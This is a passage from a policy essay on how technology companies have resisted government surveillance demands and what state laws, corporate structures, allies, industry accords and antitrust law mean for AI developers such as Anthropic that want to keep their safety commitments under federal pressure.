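Alan Rozenshtein, then a Justice Department lawyer, proposed a general account of such disputes in *Surveillance Intermediaries*, a *Stanford Law Review* article whose abstract appears in Anderson (2017), *Alan Z. Rozenshtein on Digital Communications and Data Storage Companies*. Surveillance intermediaries are companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook that hold people's communications and whose cooperation the government needs to access them. Rozenshtein argued that these companies have financial and ideological reasons to resist, and identified three ways they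 do so.

Companies have resisted surveillance demands in three ways. The first is litigation and procedure, where the company refuses informal requests, insists on a proper legal order, does the minimum the order requires, and goes to court when it thinks the order is unlawful. The second is technical design, where the company makes its product harder to surveil, as Apple and WhatsApp did with encryption. The third is political mobilisation, where the company tries to win over legislators and the public, as Microsoft did in supporting the CLOUD Act.

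Rozenshtein argues more broadly that a company's resistance brings other parts of the state into the decision. An intelligence agency that gets data through quiet requests faces little oversight. Once the company objects, judges have to rule, and Congress may legislate. Departments responsible for trade or diplomacy may also intervene, as American officials did when Britain's order to Apple leaked.

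*Cooperation or Resistance?* examines more cases and finds that companies are less consistent than this account suggests. Western Union secretly gave US intelligence agencies copies of international cables for 30 years after the Second World War, stopped after Congress exposed the practice, and began cooperating informally again after the September 2001 attacks. In the first half of 2017, Facebook, Google and Twitter each supplied at least some data in response to about 80% of American law enforcement requests. The chapter attributes resistance largely to circumstances such as bad publicity. For instance, Google refused a broad subpoena for users' searches in January 2006, days before it launched a censored search engine in China. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had complied with similar subpoenas without objecting, and many commentators suspected that Google wanted to improve its reputation on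 privacy.

The two accounts are compatible. Rozenshtein explains how a company can resist, while the chapter explains why the same company might not resist a year later. The high rate of compliance may also partly explain why resistance has been fairly safe for large companies, since a government that gets most of what it asks for has less reason to fight over the rest.

Rozenshtein did not think more resistance is always better. He warned that companies that redesign products on their own initiative can stop a government from using powers that a legislature gave it. The British government made much the same complaint about Apple.

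### What secrecy changed

Secrecy hinders some of Rozenshtein's methods more than others. A company cannot mobilise politically if it cannot tell anyone what it is fighting. It can still litigate, but without outside support or public scrutiny. Only technical design works as well in secret, because the company has put it in place before any order arrives. Lavabit had designed its service to encrypt customers' stored emails, but it kept the keys that protected emails in transit, and the FBI asked for those.

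| Company | What the government wanted | Penalty for refusing | What the public knew at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, 2001 | Help with an NSA programme, still redacted | Loss of an NSA contract, according to its chief executive | Nothing |
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Foreigners' communications without individual warrants | A threatened fine of $250,000 a day | Nothing |
| Lavabit, 2013 | Keys to all its customers' traffic | $5,000 a day | That it had closed, but not why |
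| Microsoft, 2013–18 | One suspect's emails, stored in Ireland | An agreed contempt finding, with no fine | The arguments and rulings |

The Yahoo and Lavabit cases show that a state can penalise a refusal the public doesn't know about. Microsoft fought the most public case and got the mildest treatment, but publicity probably contributed little to that. Its case concerned one drug suspect and a legal question that both sides wanted answered, whereas Yahoo was holding up a large intelligence programme, and Lavabit's owner had spent weeks evading orders while the FBI lost data every day.

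The penalties were also limited in kind. Judges supervised the fines, which would stop when the company complied, and no official told other businesses to avoid Yahoo or Lavabit. Only the alleged penalty against Qwest, in which an agency used its purchases to punish a supplier, resembles Anthropic's, and it has the least evidence behind it. These cases therefore support the refusal explanation for pressure in general, but they offer little evidence on whether publicity makes a government more likely to escalate to blacklisting.

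These cases show more clearly what a company loses by fighting in secret. When Microsoft appealed, the Irish government and dozens of companies and trade associations filed briefs. Yahoo had no such help, and Lavabit got it only after shutting down. Microsoft also sued over the orders that forbid providers to tell customers about government searches, and in October 2017 the Justice Department responded with strict guidelines on when its prosecutors may seek such orders.

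Secrecy makes retaliation harder to prove. Anthropic could show Judge Lin what officials had said, but whatever evidence Nacchio had was classified, and the officials who could have confirmed or denied his story had no reason to discuss it. If the NSA did take the contract away because Qwest refused, it left no public record that a court could use against it.

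## What has kept commitments in place

Yahoo and Lavabit fought in secret, with no law supporting their refusals, and gained allies only when it was too late. AI developers have more support, from state laws, unusual company structures, allies, agreements with rivals, and the value of their products. Two other things helped companies in earlier cases. Apple could truthfully say that it had no key, and Anthropic had a First Amendment claim that Judge Lin accepted. Most of these protections work better against investors and competitors than against a government customer.

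### State laws on safety frameworks

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it if they train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must explain how the company tests for and limits catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with weapons such as pathogens, serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight, and models that escape control.

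The duty to comply makes a voluntary promise legally binding. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act applies above the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It requires developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could catch companies that don't follow their published frameworks.

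The fines are too small to change a large company's decisions. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed penalties of up to $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

SB 53 forbids a developer to break its promises while pretending to keep them, but the developer can rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic gave its reasons on the day it dropped its promise to pause, so SB 53 would not have prevented the change.

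That is still useful, because customers and journalists cannot punish a secret retreat. SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report violations to the attorney general. In the earlier bargaining model, the law adds little direct penalty for a retreat but makes the reputational penalty (*A*) more likely.

### Why the laws do not bind a federal customer

SB 53 gives a developer almost no protection when a federal agency wants the developer to drop a safety commitment. The act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal body. If a company's framework requires a filter that blocks help with designing pathogens, and a federal contract requires a version without the filter, the company could deliver that version and California could not fine it.

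In Schelling's house example, the buyer wins by making a bet that he cannot escape. A law that made the concession illegal would have worked the same way, but under SB 53 the federal government can remove that constraint by writing a clause into the contract. California probably had little choice, since a state has very limited power to dictate what the federal government buys.

The law is even further from covering Anthropic's two red lines. Its definition of catastrophic risk does not include mass surveillance. The definition also excludes any lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful use of autonomous weapons.

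SB 53 requires a developer to publish any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" with each new model. Looser terms for a single government customer are presumably not "generally applicable", so a company could keep them private.

Unlike the states, Congress could ban the Pentagon from using AI in a particular way, and the Pentagon's own contract language would make such a ban especially effective. Under an "any lawful use" clause, every supplier's contract would immediately stop covering a use that Congress prohibited, without any company having to refuse it.

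Congress has not banned either use. In March 2026 two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the D.C. Circuit that no federal statute stops agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. In a brief filed with the ACLU's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they argued that this gap made Anthropic's advocacy critical to protecting privacy. In 2024 the House passed a bill against such purchases, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate did not. On weapons, Congress has mostly asked for information. For example, the defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes its directive on autonomous weapons.

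### Company structure and the stock market

Investors can end a commitment by replacing managers who turn down money. Anthropic has two defences against this. The first is its status as a Delaware public benefit corporation, which requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This status protects the board from investors' lawsuits over safety decisions, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Directors of ordinary companies can also turn down a contract if they can defend the decision as good business, so the status matters most when a refusal clearly costs more than it brings in.

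Anthropic's legal form permits a refusal but does not require one. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this form does not make directors accountable to the wider public. The company therefore added a second safeguard, a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trust elected one of five directors, rising in stages to three. It can now elect four of seven. The table follows the share classes in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

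| Who holds the shares | What they can decide |
|---|---|
| The trust (Class T) | The election and removal of four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders (Class F) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors |
| Public shareholders (Class A) | The other 49.9% of that vote |
| Mainly strategic business partners (Class N) | Almost nothing |
| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | A few limited matters |

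The trust has less power than its four board seats suggest. In October 2026 one of those seats was vacant, so the trust's appointees held three of the six filled seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the chief executive broke ties under the rules before the listing. The board's nominating committee can also reject the trust's choice for one of the four seats and put the decision to an employee vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reported that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, which Nasdaq permits because it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from some independence rules. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

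These arrangements protect a commitment mainly while the founders want to keep it. The trust was already in place in February 2026, when Anthropic kept its red lines and dropped its promise to pause in the same week. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He said he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly gave the board the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

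OpenAI's structure formally gives outsiders more power. Its non-profit foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors, and the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Legal power may also have little effect without support inside the company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back four days later. An independent review found that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of safety concerns, so the episode did not test whether a board could enforce a safety promise.

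Anthropic's listing on 19 November gave it many new shareholders, who cannot outvote the founders. Amazon and Google, which have both invested in Anthropic, are probably among the partners with non-voting shares. Hegseth's ban on contractors threatened both companies directly, which could have given them a strong motive to make Anthropic give way, but their shares give them almost no vote.

Shareholders can still sell their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to discount the stock, and a low price would make it harder for the company to raise money for computing power. Staff who own shares also lose money if a dispute with the government lowers the share price, which might make them less willing to support the next refusal.

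Disclosure rules probably help keep commitments in place. Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Someone who bought shares after that warning would struggle to claim the company had hidden the risk. Shareholders can also sue a listed company for misleading them, so Anthropic would take a legal risk if it advertised its red lines after secretly abandoning them.

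Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once most of them have left, their special share will disappear and the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

### Allies in court and in rival laboratories

Anthropic's allies in court were useful because they were mostly defending their own interests. In April 2026, four technology trade associations filed TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) with the D.C. Circuit. They explained that a Section 4713 determination covers anything a supplier uses to perform an affected contract, so it worried firms that had only used Claude to write software. They argued that if an agency could turn a contract dispute into a security finding without following the required steps, "the procurement framework Congress built protects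 no one".

Two of the four, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), had opposed SB 53 unless California amended it, while Anthropic supported it. They evidently did not need to share Anthropic's views on safety to back the company in this case. Their brief defended a supplier's right to negotiate terms without arguing that these particular terms were wise. An association can also speak for companies that might not want to sign by name while the government is punishing a competitor.

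On 20 October, 17 former senior national security officials who had served under both parties, including Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, asked the full court to rehear the case. They called the Pentagon's security finding a pretext (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Unlike the trade associations, they also discussed the red lines, writing that the Pentagon had not explained why it should have a capability for mass domestic surveillance or how it could lawfully use one.

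The briefs have achieved little so far, since Anthropic lost before the D.C. Circuit panel even though nearly all the outside groups supported it. The trade association CCIA later called the decision troubling for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, but she relied mainly on the government's posts, emails and memorandum. The outside groups probably helped most by showing that the sanctions were disrupting other businesses, which a judge might have discounted if only Anthropic had said so.

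The hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees who signed the open letter in February could not make the Pentagon withdraw its demand, but they could make it more embarrassing for their own employers to accept it. Both companies signed agreements with the Pentagon anyway. The employees' pressure may have helped OpenAI get tighter wording, but it did not protect Anthropic, because both companies still replaced Claude.

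### Promises that every developer makes

If every capable developer kept the same limit, a government would gain nothing by punishing one of them, because the next supplier would also refuse. Blacklisting all of them would leave it without the technology. Competitors could not profit from the limit either. In the earlier example of a delayed model, the company's loss more than doubled when a single rival did not wait.

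Both dangers return if even one developer defects. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all refused the Pentagon's clause in February 2026, xAI would still have defected, although officials did not yet see Grok as a full substitute for Claude.

The broadest shared promise so far is an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

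*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That may be too harsh now that the auditors have a deadline. All six companies have to pay for audits, so paying puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others. But a voluntary agreement contains only what its least willing member will accept, and a company can leave without breaking the law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

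Binding terms would stop a company from leaving, but they would also let the government decide what companies promise. The reported terms cover how developers check their own models, and none limits what a government may do with a model. An administration that had spent months punishing a supplier for setting such limits was unlikely to propose them. The accord could help developers compete less recklessly, but it offers nothing to a company in Anthropic's position in February.

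OpenAI proposed a more ambitious promise on 30 November. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that each developer show it has adequate safeguards before passing a limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

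Developers need an agreed measure, since otherwise one could pass a limit without the others noticing. Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Relying on it would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks and can make it far more capable without making it much better at predicting text.

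Kaplan objects to the measure, not to the idea of a shared limit. In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it regardless of what its rivals did, but would slow development only if the whole industry did. Both companies have therefore said they would accept limits if others did, but neither has accepted one. Even a successful agreement would restrict how capable models become, not how a government uses them.

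Antitrust law is a further obstacle because it generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and good motives are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding to protect public safety. A joint refusal by AI developers would more closely resemble the boycott in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), in which lawyers in Washington together stopped taking poor defendants' cases until the city raised their pay. The Court held the boycott illegal even though the customer was a government.

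AI developers that jointly refused to support mass surveillance would have a better defence than those lawyers, who stood to gain financially. But the Justice Department enforces antitrust law, so the administration they were refusing could also prosecute them. Each company can lawfully adopt the same limit on its own, which is safer but gives the others no assurance that the limit will hold. Altman said in February that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and accepted the Pentagon's clause the next day.

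### A product the state cannot easily replace

Officials have reason to tolerate conditions from a supplier they cannot do without. That may be why Michael kept drafting a contract with Amodei even after Hegseth had announced the blacklisting. Within weeks, the government was interested in Mythos, which is further evidence that a useful enough model can soften officials' hostility.

The same dependence gives a government a reason to compel the supplier. The cases suggest that the government's response depends on how long replacing the supplier would take.

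| How hard the product is to replace | What the state can do about a refusal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Buy from someone else | Google's drone software, 2018 |
| Possible within months | Blacklist the supplier and put up with the disruption | Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 |
| Apparently impossible | Accept the refusal or compel help | Access to Farook's iPhone, 2016 |

The FBI's case against Apple shows most clearly the danger of being hard to replace, because the FBI dropped it once someone else could open the phone. Hegseth likewise threatened to use the Defense Production Act against a supplier whose model the military was already using. By contrast, no official is known to have threatened to compel Google in 2018, when Microsoft and Amazon were also working on Maven.

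Compulsion works less well on an AI developer than on a steel mill. A government could perhaps force a company to hand over its current model, but the next one depends on researchers who can resign and on training choices that officials would find hard to supervise. A model supplied under orders would fall behind its competitors within months. The government would probably get more from a willing supplier with a slightly weaker model, which may be one reason the administration dropped the threat.

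A developer also weakens its bargaining power by using it, because the government turns to other suppliers. Claude owed much of its position on the classified networks to Anthropic arriving first. Two months after the blacklisting, the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight companies. Anthropic could hope to regain its leverage only by building a model that nobody else could match, as it did for a while with Mythos.

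A company that relies on being irreplaceable has to stay ahead of its rivals, which makes it harder to slow down for safety. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes a plan to use its models to speed up its own research and warns that the company will lose to competitors if the plan fails. That kind of competition led Anthropic to give up its promise to pause. Anthropic may have to avoid making that promise again to keep the lead that helps it refuse a government's demands.
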